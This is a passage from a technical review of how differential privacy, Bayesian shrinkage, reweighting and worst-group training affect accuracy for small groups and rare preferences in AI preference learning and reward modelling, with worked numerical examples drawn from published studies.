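In the original Adult data, women are the smaller group but lose less accuracy. Their incomes are easier to predict, with the ordinary model right for 91% of women and 76% of men. In the Dutch data, men lose more accuracy when the groups are the same size, but women lose more when two-thirds of the women are removed.

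Xu and colleagues explain this with a bound on the error in a group's average gradient. For a simplified version of DP-SGD, the expected error is at most

C/(bε) + the average amount by which the group's gradients exceed C

where b is the number of the group's examples in the batch. The noise term, C/(bε), shrinks as the group grows. The clipping term depends on how badly the model fits the group, whatever its size. A small group that resembles everyone else may therefore lose little, while a large group with complicated data may lose a lot. A group that is both small and hard to fit pays both costs, and that describes people with rare preferences.

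One remedy is a variant called DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping bound. The bound is higher if more of the group's gradients exceed a common threshold. With this method, the 8s lost only 4.3 points and the 2s lost 2.8. But it needs a group label for every training example, and groups with lower bounds get stronger privacy than the others.

### Weaker privacy for the groups with worse accuracy

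Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) found in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* that groups who lose accuracy also get weaker privacy. The single ε that comes with DP-SGD is a worst case, which assumes that every gradient is as long as clipping allows. Examples with shorter gradients affect the model less, so Yu and colleagues estimated a separate ε for each example from the length of its gradients during training.

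On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. The model was least accurate on cats and most accurate on cars, and the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats. In classifying gender from photographs of faces, the model was least accurate for Asian faces and most accurate for Indian faces, and the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian faces. Group size alone does not explain this gap, because the Indian group was also small. It had about 2,800 photographs, compared with 2,000 for the Asian group and 7,000 for the white group.

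Everyone got at least the guaranteed level of privacy, but people whom the model fitted badly got the least protection beyond it. Yu and colleagues point out that giving more weight to underserved examples would make this worse by increasing their influence on the model. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) report a related result in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy. In models trained without privacy noise, requiring equal treatment of groups made it easier for an attacker to work out whether members of disadvantaged groups were in the training data.

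### Noise in census counts

Small populations can face the same problem in official statistics. The US Census Bureau added privacy noise to the counts it published from the 2020 census. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that used noisy census data to decide where to print election materials in minority languages, how to divide school funds for disadvantaged children, and how to apportion seats in a legislature. The noise led to errors in all three decisions and affected some places much more than others.

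Thresholds are one reason. Suppose a town must print ballots in a minority language if at least 5% of its voters speak it. The town has 1,000 voters, and 52 speak the language, two more than the required 50. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the published count falls below 50 about 41% of the time, and the speakers lose their ballots. In a city with 100,000 voters and 5,200 speakers, the percentage is the same, but the speakers would practically never lose their ballots because the city qualifies by 200 people and the noise is no larger.

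With school funds, by contrast, small districts often received more than their true share, and larger ones could receive less. One cause is that statisticians replace negative counts with zero, because a published count cannot be negative. With the same noise and this correction, a district with five eligible children has an average published count of about eight, while the average for a district with 5,000 does not change. So the noise makes results for small populations less reliable, but the errors can favour those populations.

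### What later work corrected

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained with and without privacy noise on four tasks. The noise widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training, as in the earlier studies, but narrowed them when training concentrated on the worst-served group. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as regularization, discouraging the model from memorizing its training examples.

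*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) challenges the 2019 result more directly. Its private models started from pre-trained image classifiers and were nearly as accurate as non-private ones. The gaps between subgroups were not systematically larger with privacy than without it. The paper proposes that earlier studies found large gaps because their private models were inaccurate in general. Pre-training alone cannot explain the difference, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from a pre-trained model in their experiments on faces.

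This is encouraging for language models, which learn a lot from public text before learning from any private preferences. Ferry and colleagues also report a theorem that the effect of privacy on fairness shrinks proportionally as the training set grows. But neither result removes the limit on what a private model can learn from three people.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) still summarizes the literature as showing that DP-SGD can amplify disparities for underrepresented groups. It adds that private synthetic data, which some developers use instead of real records, can preserve overall accuracy but often worsens fairness for minorities. Together, the experiments suggest that a well-tuned private model can serve moderately small groups about as well as a non-private one, while a poorly tuned one may serve them badly with little effect on its average accuracy.

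### Private preference learning

A model trained on people's preferences can reveal individual choices. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who compares the trained model's scores for two answers to guess which one a person preferred. Ordinary DPO training improved these guesses by about 10 percentage points more for pairs in the training data than for new pairs, so the model had memorized some individual choices. With the paper's private method, PrivDPO, at ε = 0.5, this difference was 0.01 points on the same dataset.

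In DPO, the gradient for a preference pair is a number multiplied by a direction that depends only on the prompt and the two answers. Reversing the person's choice changes only the number. If the text is public and only the choice is secret, PrivDPO can therefore protect the choice by randomizing that number instead of adding noise to billions of weights.

At ε = 1, PrivDPO adds 0.58 to the number with probability 73% and subtracts 1.58 otherwise, so the changes cancel out on average. But the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.96, which is large because the original number lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over a batch of 64 similar pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.12, but for a group with only two pairs in the batch, it is still 0.68. Unbiased noise therefore helps a group only when the group supplies enough pairs for the noise to average out.

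The table shows how often a model with 3 billion parameters ordered test pairs correctly on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

| Method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO | One choice | 1 | 63.6% |
| Randomized labels | One choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| DP-SGD | One choice with its text | 16 | 55% |

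PrivDPO loses only 1.2 points overall, though this average could hide a larger loss for a small group.

Wu and colleagues tested randomized labels with a smaller language model and 38,821 preference pairs from a similar dataset. The model's win rate on held-out preferences was 53.8% before any preference training. After training with randomized labels, it was 60.7% at ε = 2, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 53.0% at ε = 0.1. Their formula for effective sample size helps explain the decline. At ε = 0.1, all 38,821 pairs carry about as much information as 97 pairs with unrandomized labels, so the model is in effect learning from few examples.

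Protecting only the choice is not enough when the prompt itself is private. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer who asks a chatbot about medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The paper's method protects the prompt, both answers and the choice. It adds noise only while training the reward model, then uses that model's scores to choose among answers from an existing language model, which causes no further privacy loss.

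For a reward model with d weights and n preference pairs, they prove that the loss from imperfect answers is at most about

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The privacy part, d/(n²ε²), falls faster than the sampling part as n grows, so it matters mainly when data are scarce. Suppose the formula also holds for a group that has to learn only five weights on shared features. At ε = 0.1 and with 80 examples, the sampling part is 0.06 and privacy adds 0.08. With 8,000 examples, privacy adds only about 1% to the sampling part.

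Cho and Sun trained a private reward model on 32,000 pairs. It ordered 58.9% of test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Quadrupling ε, which reduces the noise, raised accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that something other than noise limited it. Cho and Sun kept the underlying language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer, which they acknowledge caps performance. The training set was also large enough to average out noise that would overwhelm a group with 80 pairs.

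No 2025 or 2026 work on private preference learning appears to report accuracy by demographic group or by how rare a preference is. Anthropic-HH can't be used for this because it has no information about who made each choice. The Reddit summaries that Jiang and colleagues also used would be more suitable. Researchers could repeat the P-RLHF experiment on long and short summaries with PrivDPO, vary the number of people who prefer short ones, and measure how quickly accuracy for the minority falls as ε decreases.

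### Protecting one comparison or one person

PrivDPO, randomized labels and Cho and Sun's method all protect each comparison separately. A person who uses a personalized model supplies many comparisons, which together reveal much more than any one does. If each of 40 comparisons has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all 40 together is only ε = 40. This allows them to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^40, an 18-digit number, which is no protection in practice.

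*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore defines a guarantee that covers all of a person's labels at once. This differs from protecting each label separately, unless each person supplies only one. Jiang and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Protecting all of a person's labels together requires much more noise than protecting each label on its own. To get a total of ε = 1 for 40 separately randomized labels, each label can use only ε = 0.025. The device would then report the true choice 50.6% of the time, and all 40 reports together would carry less than a hundredth as much information as one ordinary comparison. Reporting a single choice at ε = 1 and discarding the other 39 would be better, but that report would still carry only about a fifth as much information as an ordinary comparison, which is too little for few-example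 personalization to work.

A trusted developer can do better by collecting the true choices and adding noise only to totals over many people. The number of people in a group then matters more than the number of comparisons. For example, the eight Indigenous participants in PRISM may supply as many as 360 preference pairs. If a researcher publishes the share of these pairs in which they chose the shorter answer, and protects each pair separately at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.004. If the researcher instead averages the eight people's individual shares and protects each person at the same ε, the standard deviation is 0.18, and collecting more comparisons from the same eight people would not reduce it.

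Personalization can avoid part of this harm. A person's own weights or embedding can stay in their account or on their device, and they don't need noise because they don't have to be hidden from their owner. Only the shared part of the model, which everyone receives, then needs noise. The model can still fit people whose preferences the shared features already express. People with rare preferences would still need the shared part to learn features that few others use, which the noise would make harder.

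## Bayesian borrowing: whom it helps and whom it hurts

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a small group prefers the shorter of two answers, and has ten choices from that group and thousands from everyone else. The group's own choices give a noisy estimate, and the average across all groups may be wrong for this one. Bayesian borrowing, also called partial pooling or shrinkage, combines the two by moving the group's estimate some distance towards everyone else's. Models can also borrow through shared features, which determine the preferences a model can express.

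### How the formula sets the weights

The basic formula is

estimate = ω × own + (1 − ω) × population, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here "own" is the rate in the group's own data and "population" is the average rate across groups. V is the sampling variance of the group's own rate, which is p(1 − p)/n for a true rate p and n choices. τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups. A group with many choices has a small V, so ω is close to 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the group's own data. If the true rates differ little, ω is close to 0 and all groups get nearly the same estimate.

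These weights minimize the average squared error over all groups. If a group's true rate is a distance δ from the population average, sampling noise adds ω²V to its expected squared error, and the pull towards the average adds (1 − ω)²δ². Since δ² averages τ² across all groups, the average error is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². Minimizing this over ω gives the formula above and reduces the average error from V to ωV.

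But an individual group may be much further from the average than τ² suggests. Borrowing improves on the group's own data only if ω²V + (1 − ω)²δ² is less than V, which simplifies to

δ² < V + 2τ²

For example, suppose τ² = 0.01, so groups' true rates typically differ from the average by about 0.1. The population rate is 0.5 and each group supplies ten choices. For a group with a true rate of 0.55, borrowing lowers the expected squared error from 0.025 to 0.003. For a group at 0.8, it raises the error from 0.016 to 0.036, because ω is only 0.38, which pulls the average estimate down to 0.62. The table also shows the error of a generic model that predicts 0.5 for every group. All figures assume the developer knows τ² and V.

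| Group's true rate | Generic model | Own ten choices | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0000 | 0.0250 | 0.0020 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0248 | 0.0033 |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0228 | 0.0130 |
| 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0210 | 0.0205 |
| 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.0160 | 0.0364 |

Whether borrowing hurts a group depends on the alternative. The group at 0.8 would do better with its own data alone, but borrowing still gives it less than half the error of the generic model. For the group at 0.55, borrowing is far better than using its own data alone but slightly worse than the generic model. If groups' true rates follow a normal distribution, only about 4% of groups do worse by borrowing than by using their own data alone. Nearly half do worse than with the generic model, but these are the groups closest to the average, and their losses are tiny.

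The same formula applies to fitted weights. For the twelve airline pilots with average tastes, fitting from scratch would give an error of about 0.08, and an ω of 0.5 would cut that to about 0.02.

With more data, borrowing harms outlying groups less but harms more of them. At 100 choices, it raises the error for the group at 0.8 by only 0.001, down from 0.020 at ten choices. But the range of groups that do better with borrowing than with their own data alone narrows from about 0.30–0.70 to 0.35–0.65, so borrowing now slightly raises the error for the group at 0.70.

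### When borrowing reverses a ranking

A reward model can get a rate wrong and still put two answers in the right order. In the example above, borrowing never reverses the order in a group's own data, because it pulls every estimate towards 0.5 but not past it. Borrowing could reverse the order if the population preferred the opposite answer to the group.

Suppose groups choose the shorter answer 30% of the time on average, but one group chooses it 70% of the time. With τ² still at 0.01 and ten choices, ω is 0.32. The estimate exceeds 50% only if the group picks the shorter answer all ten times, which has a 3% chance of happening. The model's expected accuracy for this group is 31%, compared with 66% if it relied on the ten choices alone.

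With so few choices, this looks just like pooling bias, but more data from the group will correct it. The estimate averages 50% after 21 choices from the group, and after 100 the model almost always ranks the shorter answer first.

This group is four standard deviations from the average, and a normal distribution would practically rule it out. Real preferences need not follow one.

### What the James–Stein theorem guarantees

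A developer seldom knows τ² but can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to sampling noise from the variance of the groups' observed rates. Learning the amount of borrowing from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that an estimator of this kind has a lower total expected squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are. The theorem requires at least three groups with equal, normally distributed noise, or four if the estimates shrink towards the groups' own average.

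The guarantee covers only the total error over all groups, so borrowing can still make the estimate for one group worse. A simulation in the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* estimates ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and an outlier at 4. Over a thousand runs, borrowing reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The combined error for the nine fell from 9.04 to 6.09, but the error for the outlier rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

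An outlier group also reduces the gain for the others, as *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out. It raises the estimate of τ², which raises ω for all groups, so the ordinary ones borrow less than they should.

A developer could minimize the largest error of any group instead of the total error. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as an open question in preference learning, asking whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, a separate preference for each subgroup or each person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

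### PEBS, a test on real raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used partial pooling to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. PRISM's ratings run from 0 to 100, and people differ both in how high they rate a typical answer and in how much of the scale they use. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater:

predicted rating = α × score + β

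The offset β is the rater's baseline, and the slope α is how many rating points one unit of reward adds. The last step shrinks each rater's α and β towards the population's values, with a separate ω for each.

The test covered 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. A single line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Separate lines for each rater cut that error by 7.02%, to 23.7 points, and PEBS cut it by 8.58%, to 23.3. Most of the gain came from giving raters their own lines, and borrowing added a little more.

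Borrowing made a bigger difference when raters had few ratings. PEBS beat the single line from five ratings onwards, while separate lines needed 20 to match it. But at about three ratings, PEBS did worse than the single line. This should not happen on average if the formula has the right τ² and V, so one of its assumptions, such as that all raters are equally noisy, probably fails with so few ratings.

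Compared with the single line, PEBS reduced the error for 1,002 raters and increased it for 392, or 28.1%. The formula suggests that most of the 392 are ordinary raters, although Raj describes the increases as the usual trade-off of shrinkage, which can be wrong for a rare, truly extreme rater. A rater with an average baseline has almost no error to correct, so fitting a personal line mostly adds noise. For an extreme rater, the single line is so far off that even a heavily shrunk estimate improves on it. Baselines in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points. For raters with 20 ratings each, the formula predicts a small loss for those whose baselines are within about 4 points of the average, or roughly 31% of these raters if baselines are normally distributed.

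Extreme raters are worse off with borrowing than with separate lines. With six ratings, ω for the baseline is about 0.56, and the break-even condition implies that a rater more than about 18 points from the average would do better without borrowing.

PEBS also made the model's probabilities for people's recorded choices more accurate, reducing the negative log-likelihood on held-out preference pairs by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero because a minority of raters with atypical baselines accounted for the gain. Baselines cancel out when two answers are compared, so the improvement for these raters presumably came through their slopes.

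Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained how people used the scale. Only the link between gender and baseline remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation. Demographic averages therefore can't replace a rater's own data. But we can learn little about very small groups from these results. If eight of the 1,394 raters shared an identity and all had baselines 11 points above the average, that identity would explain only about 0.6% of the variation. The six features also do not include ethnicity or religion.

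### Why PEBS leaves the ranking unchanged

PEBS uses the same line for all of a rater's answers, so as long as α is positive, the answer with the higher score gets the higher predicted rating. For example, if two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted ratings are 60 and 50 for a rater with α = 10 and β = 40, and 80 and 75 for a rater with α = 5 and β = 70, so the same answer comes first for both. Accuracy on PRISM preference pairs was 68.34% both with PEBS and with the single line.

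PEBS on its own therefore can't raise minority accuracy. A rater who consistently prefers the responses that the reward model scores lower would need a negative α, but borrowing pulls α towards the population's positive value. Only one of the 1,394 raters ended up with a negative α, and it was close to zero. Either hardly anyone in PRISM has such preferences, or borrowing pulled their α above zero.

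The corrected scores can still affect rankings indirectly. Raj used them to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on those pairs with DPO. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points with one language model and 12.9 with another. These are averages, so they do not show whether accuracy rose for people with rare preferences.

PEBS failed with some base models when Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of scored answers. The dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, including coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater. After training on coherence scores, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but more than doubled it with Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. The two models that failed had each given the answers such similar scores that there was little variation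 to fit a line to, although Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. On PRISM, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including a smaller Llama.

### Capping how far an estimate can move

In 1971 Efron and Morris proposed compromises between borrowing and relying on a group's own data. One of them, the limited-translation estimator, borrows as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the group's own result.

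*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses baseball to show how borrowing can hurt an unusual individual. Early in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 attempts, an average of .400, while 18 players together averaged .265. Borrowing lowered the prediction for Clemente to .294, but he averaged .346 over the rest of the season. When borrowing could move a prediction no more than one standard error from the player's own average, the prediction for Clemente was .334. Across the 18 players, this cap reduced the total benefit of borrowing by only about 10%.

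The cap also limits how much borrowing can hurt any group. If borrowing can move an estimate by at most m standard errors, a group's expected squared error is never more than 1 + m² times what it would be using only the group's own data. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares several such rules. With m at about 0.5, the error for a group exactly at the average falls by 58%, while no group's error rises by more than about 25%. Raising m to 1 cuts the error at the average by 85%, but an outlier's error can double. In the earlier example, a cap of half a standard error would limit the error for the group at 0.8 to about 0.020, compared with 0.036 under ordinary borrowing.

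*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* applies the idea to models with many weights. If a group's own estimate is within a distance λ of the shared one, the group gets the shared estimate. Otherwise, its estimate moves by λ towards the shared one. With λ = 0.1 and a shared estimate of 0.5, a group whose own estimate is 0.55 gets 0.5, and one whose own estimate is 0.8 gets 0.7.

Nobody appears to have published a test of capped borrowing on preference data. Capped borrowing would be easy to add to PEBS or to any method that fits a few weights per user, and its guarantee matters most for groups with rare preferences.

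### Borrowing only from similar groups

Borrowing from the overall average helps little when groups fall into clusters with very different preferences. Suppose half of all groups choose the shorter answer 20% of the time and half choose it 80% of the time. The average is 50%, which is far from both rates. With ten choices per group, borrowing from that average cuts the error by only 15%. Borrowing instead from the many other groups with the same rate would remove nearly all of the error. *Cluster-Seeking James–Stein Estimators* (2016) develops estimators that look for such clusters in the data and shrink towards them.

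Researchers have tested this approach on preference data more than the other approaches, with mixed results. Raj compared PEBS with P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, in a stricter test that held out whole conversations. PEBS cut rating error by 5.88% and P-GenRM cut it by 8.13%. But in Dong, Hu and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, copying the model of the most similar existing user did only about as well as using the generic model.

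Clusters also bring back the problem of small samples. With three choices per group, a group from the 80% camp has about a one in ten chance of looking as if it belongs to the other camp, and it would then borrow from the wrong groups. A group with a unique preference has no suitable cluster, and if it forms its own, it has no other group to borrow from.

Another option is to shrink a group's estimate towards a prediction based on what the developer already knows about that group. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, explains when this is appropriate. Ordinary borrowing assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has reason, before seeing the data, to expect a higher value in one group than another. If a cancer drug targets a particular molecule, patients with and without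 that molecule are not exchangeable. The guidance suggests including such known differences in the model and borrowing only on the variation they don't explain.

The same applies to preferences. A developer who knows that a religious group avoids alcohol can expect its members to choose differently between recipes, and should not pull those choices towards the average. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) studies how to learn a new user's preferences from few choices. One of its benchmark methods estimates the mean and spread of preferences from earlier users, then shifts the starting point for a new user according to known facts about that person. Raj's results on PRISM suggest that basic demographic facts would not shift that starting point much, at least for how people use a rating scale.

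### Heavy-tailed priors

In Bayesian terms, the distribution of true values across groups is the prior. The basic formula assumes a normal prior, which makes extreme true values so unlikely that the formula treats most of an extreme result as noise. A heavy-tailed prior allows for a few extreme groups, so it pulls estimates for ordinary groups strongly towards the average but leaves estimates for outliers closer to their own data.

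*Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) shows how much estimates can differ between shrinkage methods. A study of 6,033 genes compared their activity in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. For a gene with an observed difference of 4 standard errors, James–Stein shrinkage gave an estimate of 0.90, while a method that learned the shape of the distribution gave 2.56. The learned prior put about 82% of genes at exactly zero and spread the rest widely.

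A developer needs many cases to learn that shape. Efron notes that the detail would hardly be visible with 20 or fewer. A dataset like PRISM may contain enough individuals to estimate how common unusual tastes are, but a survey with 22 demographic groups almost certainly does not. With so few groups, the developer would have to choose the weight of the tails by judgment.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) relaxes the normal assumption. It treats each user's preferences as a draw from an unknown population, which may be a single normal distribution or a few distinct types. Raj mentions heavy-tailed priors only as a possible extension, but one result suggests that an extension is needed. PEBS has a formula that predicts its benefit from a short pilot, and the predictions were within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of ratings. On MultiPref, where people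 state preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes the miss to the normal assumption. Few-example personalization commonly uses yes/no choices, which are even coarser than a five-point scale.

### Discounts used in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use results from adults to judge a drug for children. The FDA warns that unless researchers give the adult data less weight, it would often overwhelm the children's data, whatever the children's trial found.

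A power prior gives each outside observation a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.02, 1,000 choices from other people count as 20. If those people choose the shorter answer half the time and a group chooses it in 8 of its 10 cases, the combined estimate is 60%. But a fixed weight borrows the same amount whether or not the group agrees with everyone else. The basic shrinkage formula has a similar weakness, since ω depends on τ² and V but not on the group's distance from the average. The right weight is also hard to choose, as *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* points out, so some versions estimate it from the data.

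The commensurate prior borrows more from old data when they match the new data more closely. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, it centres the new value on the old one and adds a parameter for how closely the two match. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* simulated trials that reused old control groups. Ignoring the old data gave the largest errors when the studies were alike, while full pooling gave the largest errors when they differed moderately or greatly. The commensurate prior borrowed the least of all the borrowing methods.

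Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, argues that the final FDA guidance should ask companies to test their methods on cases where the borrowed information is wrong, because a strong prior centred on the wrong value can badly distort an estimate. Developers of personalized models could run similar tests by simulating groups increasingly far from the average. No one appears to have published a test of any of these clinical-trial priors on preference data.

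They would also have trouble recognizing an unusual group from a handful of choices. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes a robust prior that mixes an informative distribution with a vague one, in proportions the researcher sets in advance. Suppose a developer gives 90% weight to a distribution of group rates centred on 50% with τ² = 0.01, and 10% weight to one in which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. For a group that chooses the shorter answer 8 times out of 10, the estimate is 61%, compared with 59% without the vague part. The difference is small because an ordinary group could also produce that result by chance. Equal weights would raise the estimate to 68% but reduce the benefit of borrowing for ordinary groups.

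If the group instead chooses the shorter answer 80 times out of 100, the 90/10 mixture places more weight on the vague part than on the informative one. But the group needs less protection in this case, because the informative part alone would give an estimate of 74%, and the mixture raises it only to 77%.

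## Minimum representation, reweighting and worst-group training

Bayesian borrowing makes better use of the few examples from a small group. A developer can also collect more examples from the group, give its existing ones more weight, or train the model to do better for whichever group it serves worst. Each of these three methods sets a kind of minimum for the group, but only collecting more examples adds information about what the group wants.

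### Four kinds of floor

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 20 of them from a small group. The table shows what a developer would have to do to meet each kind of floor.

| Floor | Example | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | 80 pairs from each group | Collect 60 more pairs from the group |
| Minimum share | 5% of all pairs from each group | Collect 32 more pairs from the group, or discard 600 of the others |
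| Minimum weight | 5% of the total weight in training for each group | Multiply the weight of the group's pairs by 2.6 |
| Minimum performance | 65% accuracy for each group | Any method that works |

The first two are representation floors. A developer can meet a minimum share by throwing away other people's data, which leaves the group with the same 20 pairs. Only a performance floor concerns how well the model serves the group, but it may be impossible to meet if the group's members choose inconsistently.

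### Why extra weight adds no information

If the developer multiplies the weight of the 20 pairs by ten, the group's share of the total weight rises from 2% to 17%. But if the true rate is 0.8, a rate estimated from those 20 choices still has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for 200 real choices.

Extra weight also makes estimates for the whole population noisier, because they depend more on a few examples. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 467, so estimates from the 1,000 weighted pairs are about as precise as estimates from 467 unweighted pairs.

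The effect of this extra influence depends on the model. In the earlier example with 95% of people on one side and 5% on the other, a generic model's ranking changes only if each minority choice counts more than 19 times as much as a majority choice. In a model that fits separate weights for each group on shared features, counting a group's choices more heavily changes only the features, because the group's weights are fitted to its own data. In the PAFO experiment, reweighting raised minority accuracy by about 3 points.

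Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proved in *Representation Matters* that giving a group extra weight is usually less efficient than collecting more data from it. For almost any set of weights, a different mix of the same number of examples estimates the same weighted loss with less noise. If losses vary about equally within each group, the best plan is to weight all examples equally and collect more from the groups that matter most to the developer.

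Their experiments on five datasets, including skin images, book reviews and census records, are consistent with this. Reweighting and worst-group training helped most when one group had hardly any examples, and the benefit shrank as the mix of groups in the data improved. On the book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed the best-known method of worst-group training for language models. It borrows a principle from social choice theory, that society should maximize the welfare of its worst-off members, and works as follows:

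1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators. Repeat the first two steps until the assignments settle.
3. Score the language model's answers with every reward model, and find the group with the lowest average score.
4. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, then return to step 3.

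The result is a single language model for everyone, so the method compromises between groups and doesn't personalize.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a generic reward model on simulated users with two different tastes to show why such a model is not enough. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the first but only 42% for the second. If we weight the two figures by group size, overall accuracy hardly changes, from 68.6% to 68.9%, so a developer who tracked only the average would not have noticed the second group's decline.

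They then compared language models trained in each way, using GPT-4 to judge how often the answers suited each taste better than the original model's. On three pairs of tastes, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of comparisons for the group that served as the minority, while a generic model trained on ten-to-one data won 45% or 46%. However, the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF were trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, and its advantage over a generic model that also had balanced data was only 2 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the method, and it does not test a group with few examples.

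*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group idea to DPO. The method adds the group's identity to the prompt and minimizes the largest average loss of any group. In the paper's experiments, this improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. But Rolf and colleagues explain that for simple (convex) models, this kind of training has the same solution as training with some fixed set of group weights. The algorithm finds the weights automatically, but like any other weights, they add no information.

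*MPO* (2025) criticizes MaxMin-RLHF on practical grounds: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models is expensive.

### Which group is worst off?

Worst-group training can also pick the wrong group, because comparing losses tends to favor groups whose members choose inconsistently. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If a group picks the same answer 60% of the time, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.67. If another group picks the same answer 90% of the time, its loss could be as low as 0.33, but might be 0.60 because the model predicts its choices poorly. Worst-group training would then concentrate on the first group, whose loss can't be reduced.

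Comparing scores, as MaxMin-RLHF does, has a different problem. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest average. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2026) acknowledges this and avoids it by assuming that scores are a linear function of a fixed numerical representation of the text. The comparison then has a definite answer, but it depends on where the representation places zero, which is unrelated to how satisfied anyone is.

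The group with the lowest score may be the majority. In one of the paper's experiments, a minority valued only helpfulness, while the majority also valued harmlessness. The majority had the lower average score, so the method mostly favored the majority.

### Worst-group training with a small minority

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group, so it has little data for the worst-off group when that group is also small. SharedRep-RLHF repeated MaxMin-RLHF's film-review experiment, in which the majority likes positive reviews and the minority likes short ones, and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. Results for the minority came close to those for the majority only at about 20%.

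That figure is not a general threshold. In a second version of the task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, short reviews. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average score was higher than the majority's even at a 1% minority share, although the two scores measure different things.

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the worst-group objective but builds the groups' reward models from shared features. The table shows its results for the minority on this second task and on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The win rate is how often an answer scored higher on the minority's true preferences than one from a model trained on everyone's true preferences.

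| Minority's share | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" comes from the mathematics task at a 5% share. On the reviews, the gain was between 0.8 and 7.5 points. The 20-point gain is partly due to an unusually poor result for separate models, which did much better with a 1% share than with 5%. With shares of 15% and 20%, separate models did better than sharing on the mathematics task. This fits the idea that sharing helps mainly when a group has little data of its own, but the results are too erratic to show at what share the advantage ends.

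### A bound that leaves out the group's own data

*SharedRep-RLHF* also includes a theoretical result, Lemma 2, that would make minimum counts almost unnecessary. Its bound on the error in every group's reward model does not depend on n, the group's own number of examples. The bound is roughly √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the total number of examples across all groups.

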